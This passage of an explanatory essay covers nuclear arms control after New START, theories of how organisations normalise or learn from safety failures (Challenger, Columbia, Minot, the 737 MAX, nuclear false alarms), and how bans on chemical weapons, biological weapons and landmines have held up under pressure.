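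In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump wanted a new treaty that would eventually include China. According to the US government, China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. China replied that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

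Both could expand fairly quickly if they wanted to, by putting stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates:

| Where the warheads would go | Extra American warheads | Extra Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Crews could load many of the bomber weapons within days or weeks. Loading the submarines would take many months, because each has to return to port, and loading the land-based missiles would take even longer. In total, the United States could add 1,600 or 1,700 weapons, more than New START allowed altogether. The Federation thinks an expansion on that scale is highly unlikely, but expects some increases over the next few years.

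On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They set no limits and no timetable for agreeing on any. Daryl Kimball called the result "woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

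In one small change, Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when China was asked to stop building, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. That would be more than half of the American stockpile, and Trump called it "a hard thing".

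## Do organisations grow careless or learn from accidents?

A treaty can cap the number of warheads, but preventing a tired crew from loading the wrong missile depends on checks, locks and habits inside the organisation that holds the weapons. Airliners, reactors and spacecraft also depend on such safeguards. Since the 1980s, sociologists and engineers have argued about whether these safeguards last. Some think people get used to danger and let the safeguards decay. Others have studied organisations that seem to stay careful for decades.

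### How safeguards fail from the inside

The sociologist Charles Perrow began his analysis with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He reasoned that small failures are unavoidable in any large plant, and that two features of the plant's design determine whether they stay small. In a complex plant, parts affect one another in ways no designer planned. In a tightly coupled plant, processes run fast and in a fixed order, so operators cannot pause them or isolate a broken part. If a plant has both features, a few trivial failures can combine and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, calls this a normal accident, one that happens although "everyone tries very hard to play safe".

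*normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of extracts from Perrow's book, describes an oil tanker on the Mississippi that scraped a sunken wreck, which some charts showed in the wrong place. By chance, the gash was where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, and leaked past a seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, but the water spread the burning oil. Nobody was watching for a leak from the tank to the engine room because the ship wasn't designed to connect them.

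Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the design makes them inevitable, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, because each device makes the plant more complex. Designers can sometimes loosen the connections instead, as Perrow thought air traffic controllers had done. Perrow wanted society to give up a technology if this is impossible and an accident could be catastrophic. Perrow wrote in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

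The theory is hard to test, because investigators nearly always find that somebody neglected safety. In 2011 Perrow cited Fukushima as the kind of nuclear disaster that normal accidents produce. A year later, after the plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings about tsunamis, Perrow wrote that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident. By that strict definition, few famous disasters support the theory, because more often an organisation knew about a danger and tolerated it.

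The best-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at launch was 36°F. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that NASA's managers had broken the rules, but she found from the records that they had followed them, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

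Vaughan traced the decision back several years. The design allowed no damage to the seals. When engineers first found some, they studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. From then on they treated similar damage as normal. Each time the shuttle came back with slightly worse damage, they widened the range they considered safe. This is the normalisation of deviance, a term Vaughan made popular.

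In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the engineers misread the warnings. Flights without damage often followed one with damage, which persuaded them they had fixed the problem. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights, gas got past the first seal and reached the second, but they thought such cold was unlikely to return. NASA also had a schedule to keep. Senior officials reviewed every launch at four levels, but they relied on analysis from the same engineers who had accepted the damage. Nobody hid the problem, yet the people responsible for oversight could not see how serious it was.

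This explains the years before the launch better than the night before it, when engineers saw the danger and managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that those earlier years left the engineers unable to prove their case. They had no test data on how cold affected the seals, and nobody had hurried to collect any because NASA had classed the seal damage as acceptable.

NASA's good record was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the time the programme ended in 2011, two of its 135 flights had been lost, or about one in 68. At that level of risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 70%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights were compatible with both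 estimates.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures an organisation moving within a space with three edges. Past one edge it goes bankrupt, past another its staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third it loses control and has an accident. Managers push away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push away from overwork by finding easier methods. Both pushes tend to move the organisation towards the accident edge. Safety campaigns push back, but only while somebody keeps them going.

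People rarely notice how close they are to an accident, because a dangerous system usually has several layers of defence and skipping one has no visible effect. Suppose a base makes ten loading errors a year and has four independent checks, each of which catches nine errors in ten. On average, one error would get past all four checks every thousand years. If staff skipped one check, an error would get through every hundred years on average, so they could still work there for decades without seeing one.

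| Checks that staff still carry out | Average time between errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 100 years |
| 2 | 10 years |
| 1 | 1 year |

Staff could abandon half the checks and probably see nothing go wrong for years. Each group might also skip its own check because it trusts the other three to do theirs.

Rasmussen applied the model to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different departments handled passenger numbers, cargo, the berth and the timetable. Each tried to save time or money in its own work, and none could see how its choices combined with the others'. If the crew had not made the final mistake, a different accident would probably have happened later. Rasmussen therefore thought it more promising to show people where the limit of safe operation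 is and let them practise near it than to demand wide safety margins, which erode under pressure.

### Organisations that seem to stay careful

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley studied organisations that Perrow's reasoning suggested should have many accidents. These organisations included aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power station. The work grew into a school of theorists, engineers and safety experts who study "high reliability organisations", as *High reliability organizations (2019)* calls them.

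These researchers found that the organisations they studied trained constantly, kept spare people and equipment to cover for failures, and had leaders who gave safety as much weight as output. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Staff could report their own mistakes without fear. In a story the school often tells, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the airborne aircraft to bases on land, searched the deck, and publicly praised the sailor the next day.

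The US Navy's submarines provide stronger evidence. The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The last of these was the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that limited how deep a submarine could dive until independent inspectors had certified it. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968 before it had full certification. The Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since. Project managers cannot waive SUBSAFE's technical rules without approval from the officials who set them, and those officials are not responsible for budgets or delivery dates.

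The Navy's reactors also have a famous safety record, but it is not conclusive evidence that they were safer than civilian ones. By 2003 they had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Civilian power reactors had by then run for roughly 11,000 reactor-years, with two major accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If the Navy's reactors had had the same accident rate, there would still have been a 37% chance of no accidents in 5,500 reactor-years.

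*Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises both schools and calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic. The two schools disagree less than their names suggest. Perrow argued that some designs make accidents inevitable in the long run, while the Berkeley group studied how some organisations had kept accidents rare so far. They conflict directly over redundancy (backups and extra checks), which the Berkeley researchers saw as a source of safety and Perrow saw as a source of unexpected interactions.

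### Columbia and Minot

NASA repeated much of the history of *Challenger* 17 years later, despite having had a chance to learn from it. Foam insulation sometimes broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck the spacecraft. The original design did not allow for this, but the shuttle kept coming home, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. Managers ranked the problem lower than earlier cases and let the deadline for dealing with it slip past the next two flights.

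The second of those flights was *Columbia*'s, in January 2003. Foam hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers saw no need for them. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had never tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing. When investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel that July, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

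After *Challenger*, NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, brought astronauts into management and set up a new safety office. But the office lacked the direct authority that the official inquiry had recommended, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the projects they were supposed to check. In the 1990s NASA cut its safety staff, moved much of their work to a contractor, and more than halved the number of mandatory inspections. Vaughan could not tell how much of this came from forgetting, because the White House and Congress had also cut NASA's budget while expecting it to use the shuttle to build a space station on schedule.

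The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that both accidents followed the pattern Vaughan had described. But Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing them, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, so the board's conclusion is not independent support. Other people, however, had found the same weaknesses before the Columbia accident, so hindsight cannot explain their findings. In 1990 government auditors reported that NASA's safety organisation was not independent. In 1999 a review team warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risks, and in 2002 a task force said that no independent safety body had the power to stop a launch.

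The US Air Force had a similar lapse with nuclear weapons. On 29 August 2007 a crew at Minot in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with 12 cruise missiles that were supposed to carry no warheads, but six had live nuclear ones. Four groups should have checked them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The last was the aircrew, and an officer checked only the missiles under one wing, which had no nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Barksdale in Louisiana the next day and sat there for nine hours before anyone noticed the mistake. The warheads were missing for 36 hours in all, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and each could have been as powerful as ten Hiroshima bombs.

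A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, because nobody had armed the weapons. But a crash could have scattered plutonium, and the Air Force did not know for a day and a half that it had lost track of six warheads. The incident fits Rasmussen's model closely, because several defences had lapsed without visible effect until an ordinary mistake got past all of them.

The Air Force first responded by dismissing three commanders. Two of them had been in their posts for less than three months (DVIDS, *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*), so they could hardly have caused habits that took years to form. The Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, looked for wider causes and made 16 recommendations. Three and a half years after the flight, another review by the board found progress but also serious remaining problems (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*).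 It recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units. Too many inspections can teach people to focus on satisfying the inspector. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers in Montana had been cheating on tests in which they felt they needed near-perfect marks.

### Airliners

Airlines have the best long record of learning. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague calculated how many times passengers worldwide boarded a plane for each one who died in an accident or attack:

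| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer per boarding, and total deaths fell even though the number of passengers rose from about 400 million in 1973 to 4.5 billion in 2019. At the rates in the first and last rows, that works out to about 1,100 deaths a year in the 1970s and 330 recently.

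A single year can look much better or worse than the trend. The airlines' trade body, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million, with 244 deaths on board. In 2025 one Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 241 of the 242 people on the plane.

Part of this improvement came from better engines, radar and autopilots rather than organisational learning. But many improvements began with an investigation. Under an international agreement, investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. They normally publish their findings, so every airline that flies the same aircraft can use them.

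In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood a confusing chart and an instruction from controllers. According to *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard because it ran a scheme for reporting near misses, which TWA did not have.

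The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tried a national reporting system in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers did not trust it because the FAA could punish them. So in 1975 the FAA let NASA collect the reports, remove the names and publish the results. People who reported a mistake were immune from punishment except in extreme cases. NASA soon received more than 4,000 reports a year, and now gets over 100,000. After the same crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Despite the pessimism of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow wanted nuclear plants and shipping companies to have a similar reporting system.

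Even this industry can drift. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying aircraft, partly because they know the designs best and the FAA has too few engineers. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down, and late in development it made the software much more powerful. A single faulty sensor could set the software off. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots needed. As with the shuttle's seals, the overseers depended on the people they oversaw, but here some of those people also deliberately deceived them.

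In October 2018 the software forced a Lion Air flight into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157.

Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. China acted first and the United States was one of the last. American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. Congress also tightened the rules on delegated certification that year. But safety problems remained elsewhere in the company. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA responded by limiting how many of the planes Boeing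 could build.

### Nuclear accidents, locks and false alarms

The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In one of the most alarming, on 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One buried itself in a muddy field. The other came down by parachute and went through several of the steps that normally lead to an explosion.

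In 1969 Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, wrote that three of that bomb's four safety devices had not worked properly, and that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a disaster. He thought a short circuit could easily have bypassed the switch as the plane broke up. The government kept his note secret until 2013. Another reading is that the bomb had more than one safeguard because some might fail, and the last one worked.

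The Goldsboro bomber had been on airborne alert, under which the United States kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The flights continued for seven more years. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. Conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the Navy took about 80 days to find another in the sea. In January 1968 a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, again spreading plutonium. The United States ended the flights almost at once.

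The government did learn from these crashes, though slowly. By 1968 the lesson was easy to follow because the bombers mattered less, now that missiles in silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack. The accidents in Spain and Greenland had also angered allies in a way that Goldsboro had not. In 1968 the Pentagon set a new standard: a weapon in an accident should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Engineers designed weapons to meet it in the 1970s, but the Air Force kept some older ones on bombers ready for take-off until about 1990.

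Coded locks took a similar course. In 1960 members of Congress and scientists visiting bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Many officers disliked them because a lock meant to stop a thief or a rogue officer might also stop a legitimate crew from using the weapon in a war.

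Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, said in 2004 that the Air Force had got round this problem by setting the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the records. If Blair was right, the lock provided no real control for years, although a launch still required several officers to act together. Missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

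False alarms were a danger even when every weapon was secure. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a simulated attack into the live warning system. Crews put about 1,000 missiles on a low-level alert, and fighters took off. Officers realised within minutes that the alarm was false, because neither satellites nor radars had detected any launches.

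Two more alarms came in June 1980, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The warning centre constantly sent a test message that looked like an attack warning with a zero for the number of missiles, and the chip had begun to replace zeros with twos. According to Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, engineers gave the test message a different format and installed monitors so that staff could see what their own equipment was sending.

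On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had not been sure, but he expected a real attack to involve more than five missiles, and ground radars had found nothing. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Some specialists doubt that a different report from Petrov would have led to war, since Soviet commanders would also have waited for radar confirmation. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, so its public could not ask whether the system was fit for use.

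The political scientist Scott Sagan used such cases to compare the rival theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the American nuclear forces to support the high-reliability school, since they had never had an accidental war or nuclear explosion. But he found many more near misses in the archives than the public record suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, apparently a bear, and raised an alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin caused the alarm to sound there as an order to take off for war. An officer stopped the nuclear-armed fighters on the runway.

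Safeguards could also create danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that headquarters could tell a broken radio link from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, the accident would have looked to headquarters much like the start of a war.

Sagan also found that commanders had reasons to blame individuals, conceal failures or describe a near miss as proof that the system worked, which limited what their organisations could learn. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better and that good luck had played a part. But the same cases also contain evidence for the other side, because each false alarm did not match some other source of information, people noticed the mismatch in time, and the Americans fixed the faults they found in 1980. We can't say how lucky we have been without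 knowing how often those checks would have failed.

### What 81 quiet years can tell us

People often treat the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as proof that the safeguards work. Suppose the chance of such a war is the same every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is then:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
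| 5% | 1.6% |

If the risk were 1% a year, for example, the chance of a quiet record over 81 years would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%. The record is therefore no reason to reject that level of risk. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only yearly risks above about 3.6%.

Eighty-one quiet years are still some evidence about the risk. Someone who started out thinking that yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 3% were equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 64%, 31% and 6%. A yearly risk of 3% has become unlikely, but a risk of 1% is still plausible.

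The risk of nuclear war was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995, so the average risk can be low even if a few weeks were very dangerous. The absence of a large nuclear war is even less informative because such a war would have killed many of the people who might now be studying the risk, so survivors are more likely to have a record without one.

Near misses could help settle this only if we knew how close each one came to war. If there were ten serious alarms and each had a 1% chance of starting a war, we had about a 90% chance of escaping all of them. If each had a 10% chance, we had only about a 35% chance. Sagan and the high-reliability school could agree on every detail of the ten alarms and still disagree about whether 1% or 10% is closer to the true risk.

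### When organisations learn

Airlines learn quickly because they operate tens of millions of flights a year. With that many flights, a new hazard usually causes small incidents before any serious accident, and the figures soon show if a safety measure is not working. A government with nuclear weapons may go decades without a serious alarm, so it cannot easily tell whether a safeguard works.

However, an organisation can get frequent warnings and still not learn from them. The shuttle came back with some damage on every flight, and its survival reassured NASA. Someone outside the project has to examine the small failures and have the power to stop work, as SUBSAFE's officials do.

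Other operators also have to hear about the findings. In 1975 a reactor in Leningrad had an accident that revealed dangerous flaws in its design. Soviet officials did not properly inform the staff of other plants with the same design, including Chernobyl. Britain's explosives inspectors had done better a century earlier by publishing a report on accidents every year.

The accidents must also be small enough for a society to survive and study, as plane crashes are and a nuclear war might not be. An organisation that cannot risk a single failure has to learn from near misses, drills and other people's disasters, and it needs unusual discipline to take them seriously. The Navy's reactor programme had that discipline, and between 1996 and 2003 it taught the lessons of *Challenger* to more than 5,000 of its staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was not using any of its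 own accidents to train new engineers.

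## Do weapon bans survive when security worsens? Gas, germs and landmines

The main test of a weapon ban is whether governments keep it when they are at war or expect to be. Bans on poison gas have been through many such tests since 1914. The 1997 ban on landmines is going through its hardest one now, because Russia's neighbours fear an invasion.

### Gas in the two world wars

In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to fire shells designed to spread poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the agreement collapsed in steps during the first nine months of the First World War. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas drifted away. Germany did not want to miss out on a valuable weapon, so it fired 3,000 shells of irritant at British troops in October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January. Neither attack had any effect. On 22 April 1915, near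 Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French soldiers. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and both sides were soon openly firing gas shells.

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, partly because soldiers soon had masks. But it horrified people, and in 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. They could still make and store gas, and nobody would inspect them. Many also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first.

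During the Second World War Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet their armies hardly used any in battle. (The German government did use poison gas to murder prisoners in the Holocaust.) Scharre and Lamberth think the main reason was experience. In 1915 generals were desperate to break a stalemate and did not know whether gas would do it, but by 1939 they knew that it would not and that the enemy would reply with gas.

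The protocol clearly banned the use of gas, but neither side treated the ban as absolute. Britain planned to use gas on German-held ports if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Germany had invented nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly believed the Allies had them too.

If gas had simply been useless, armies would have left it alone everywhere. In fact several governments used it on enemies who had little or none:

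| War | Who used gas | Could the victims reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–1936 | Italy | No |
| China, 1937–1945 | Japan | No |
| Yemen, 1960s | Egypt | No |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1980s | Mainly Iraq | Hardly, when the attacks began |
| Syria, from 2012 | The Syrian government | No |

Four of these five governments had joined the Geneva Protocol, and the fifth, Japan, had signed it without ratifying it. The pattern suggests that fear of retaliation protected people better than the law did. But these victims also had few gas masks, so gas worked better against them than it would have against a well-equipped army.

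### Inspecting chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. Members may not make or keep chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. They must also admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors count a member's weapons, watch it destroy them, and visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making more.

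The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. By then members had destroyed 72,304 tonnes under inspection (OPCW, 2023). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the treaty (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*).

Destroying the stocks makes the ban harder to abandon in a crisis. In 1939 a government could have used gas within days of deciding to, but today most would first have to build factories, which inspectors or spies might notice. Destroying the stocks also removes the old deterrent, because a country that obeys the ban has no gas to retaliate with. The ban therefore depends more than it used to on whether inspectors can catch violations and whether other governments punish the violators.

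Both proved difficult in Syria. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but it kept other weapons and went on using gas. Investigators are still examining the attacks. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes an attack in October 2016 in which a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people.

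The inspectors had long known that Syria's account of its weapons was wrong. They listed 26 problems with it and had resolved only seven by 2026. Members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, the first time they had done this to any member, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the inspectors could search more freely. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says more than 100 others may have played a part in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets, some of the type that hit Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The search is hard even with a cooperative government. In January inspectors went to a base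 near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders, but Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

In Ukraine the dispute is mainly about tear gas. Police may use it on rioters, but the convention forbids armies to use it in war. Soldiers under attack cannot tell at once whether a gas is harmless, and they may respond with something worse, as armies did in 1915. Tear gas can also help kill people. Ukraine says Russian forces use it to drive soldiers out of trenches and buildings, then attack them in the open.

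In November 2024 the OPCW reported that it had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. It did not say who had used the gas, because its members have told it to identify attackers only in Syria. So Ukraine itself investigated a September 2024 attack, with the OPCW's help. According to *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026), Ukraine's report of November 2026 concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the gas, and cited a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

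Ukraine counts 14,000 similar incidents since Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, or about eight a day, and says soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them. Independent laboratories confirmed the gas in the samples, but Ukraine is the only source for the total and for who carried out the attacks. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that 34 countries and the European Union want the OPCW to identify those responsible.

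If Ukraine's figures are roughly right, the ban on tear gas has broken down in this war. The ban on deadlier gases seems to have held much better. The OPCW has not confirmed any battlefield use of nerve agents or mustard gas there, although Russia has suffered enormous losses and Ukraine has no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

The inspectorate could also weaken for lack of money. In November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). As of October the United States, its largest contributor, had paid 20% of its share for the year. The organisation planned to pause operations in December and reconsider its work for 2027, including its visits to Syria. If such shortages last, this control will weaken even though no government has left the treaty or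 openly rejected it.

### Germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also forbids members to make or keep the weapons it covers, but it has no inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The secret Soviet germ programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign scientists could not investigate there until after the Cold War. Western governments learned the size of the programme mainly from scientists who defected.

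From 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare important laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this kind of deadlock, since the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Members are still discussing how to strengthen the treaty. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, and risks from AI.

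The two treaties look like a natural test of whether inspection matters:

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Regular, by the OPCW | None |
| Weapons destroyed under the treaty's inspectors | 72,304 tonnes | None |
| Worst known cheating by a member | Syria hid weapons and used gas repeatedly | The Soviet Union built a huge secret programme |
| How outsiders learned of it | Samples, documents and victims | An accident and defectors |
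| Confirmed use in war by a member | Yes | No |

Judging by secret arsenals, inspection seems to help, but treaty members have used chemical weapons in war, which are inspected, and not germ weapons, which are uninspected. The two cases also differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of inspection. Germs act slowly and may infect the army that releases them, so commanders have less reason to want them. The Soviet Union also built its germ weapons programme during the Cold War, whereas the chemical treaty took effect afterwards, when Russia and the United States had less use for their ageing stocks.

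Russia allows a closer comparison because it was subject to both treaties. By September 2017 it had destroyed its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under inspection. The next year, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in an attack in England that led to a woman's death. Russia denies this. It has never opened the main military laboratories behind the Soviet germ programme to foreign inspectors, so outsiders do not know what became of all that work.

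Inspectors can apparently get rid of the thousands of tonnes of gas an army would need, but they can easily miss the small amount needed for an assassination. That limit would matter more for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. A government that hid a few grams could keep enough to start an arsenal. Inspections as good as the OPCW's might therefore achieve less against biological weapons than they have against gas.

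### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes close, and it can stay dangerous for decades. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bars members from making, keeping, trading or using these mines and requires them to clear the ones on their land. The treaty has no inspectorate. Governments report on their own stocks, and campaigners track governments' behaviour in a yearly report, *Landmine Monitor*. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines and that 32 members have finished clearing their land.

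Campaigners also point to a large fall in casualties. Common Dreams (2025) gives their figures for 1999, when the treaty took effect, and for 2023. The later numbers come from *Landmine Monitor*:

| Year | People killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 25,000 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

The 2025 total is 72% below the 1999 total, but the two may not be comparable. The 1999 figure of 25,000 is probably an estimate that allowed for unrecorded victims. *Landmine Monitor* has recorded 168,384 casualties since 1999 (Boursorama, 2026), or about 6,200 a year, and the 2025 total is slightly above that average. Early records surely missed many people, so the true annual number has probably fallen, but nobody can say by how much. The counts also include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover.

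Syria, which has not joined the treaty, accounted for about 90% of the recent worldwide increase in recorded casualties. Its total rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025, as people returned to mined land after Assad's fall. Myanmar, which also has not joined, had the most casualties in both years. Together the two countries accounted for half of the worldwide total in 2025.

### The first members to leave

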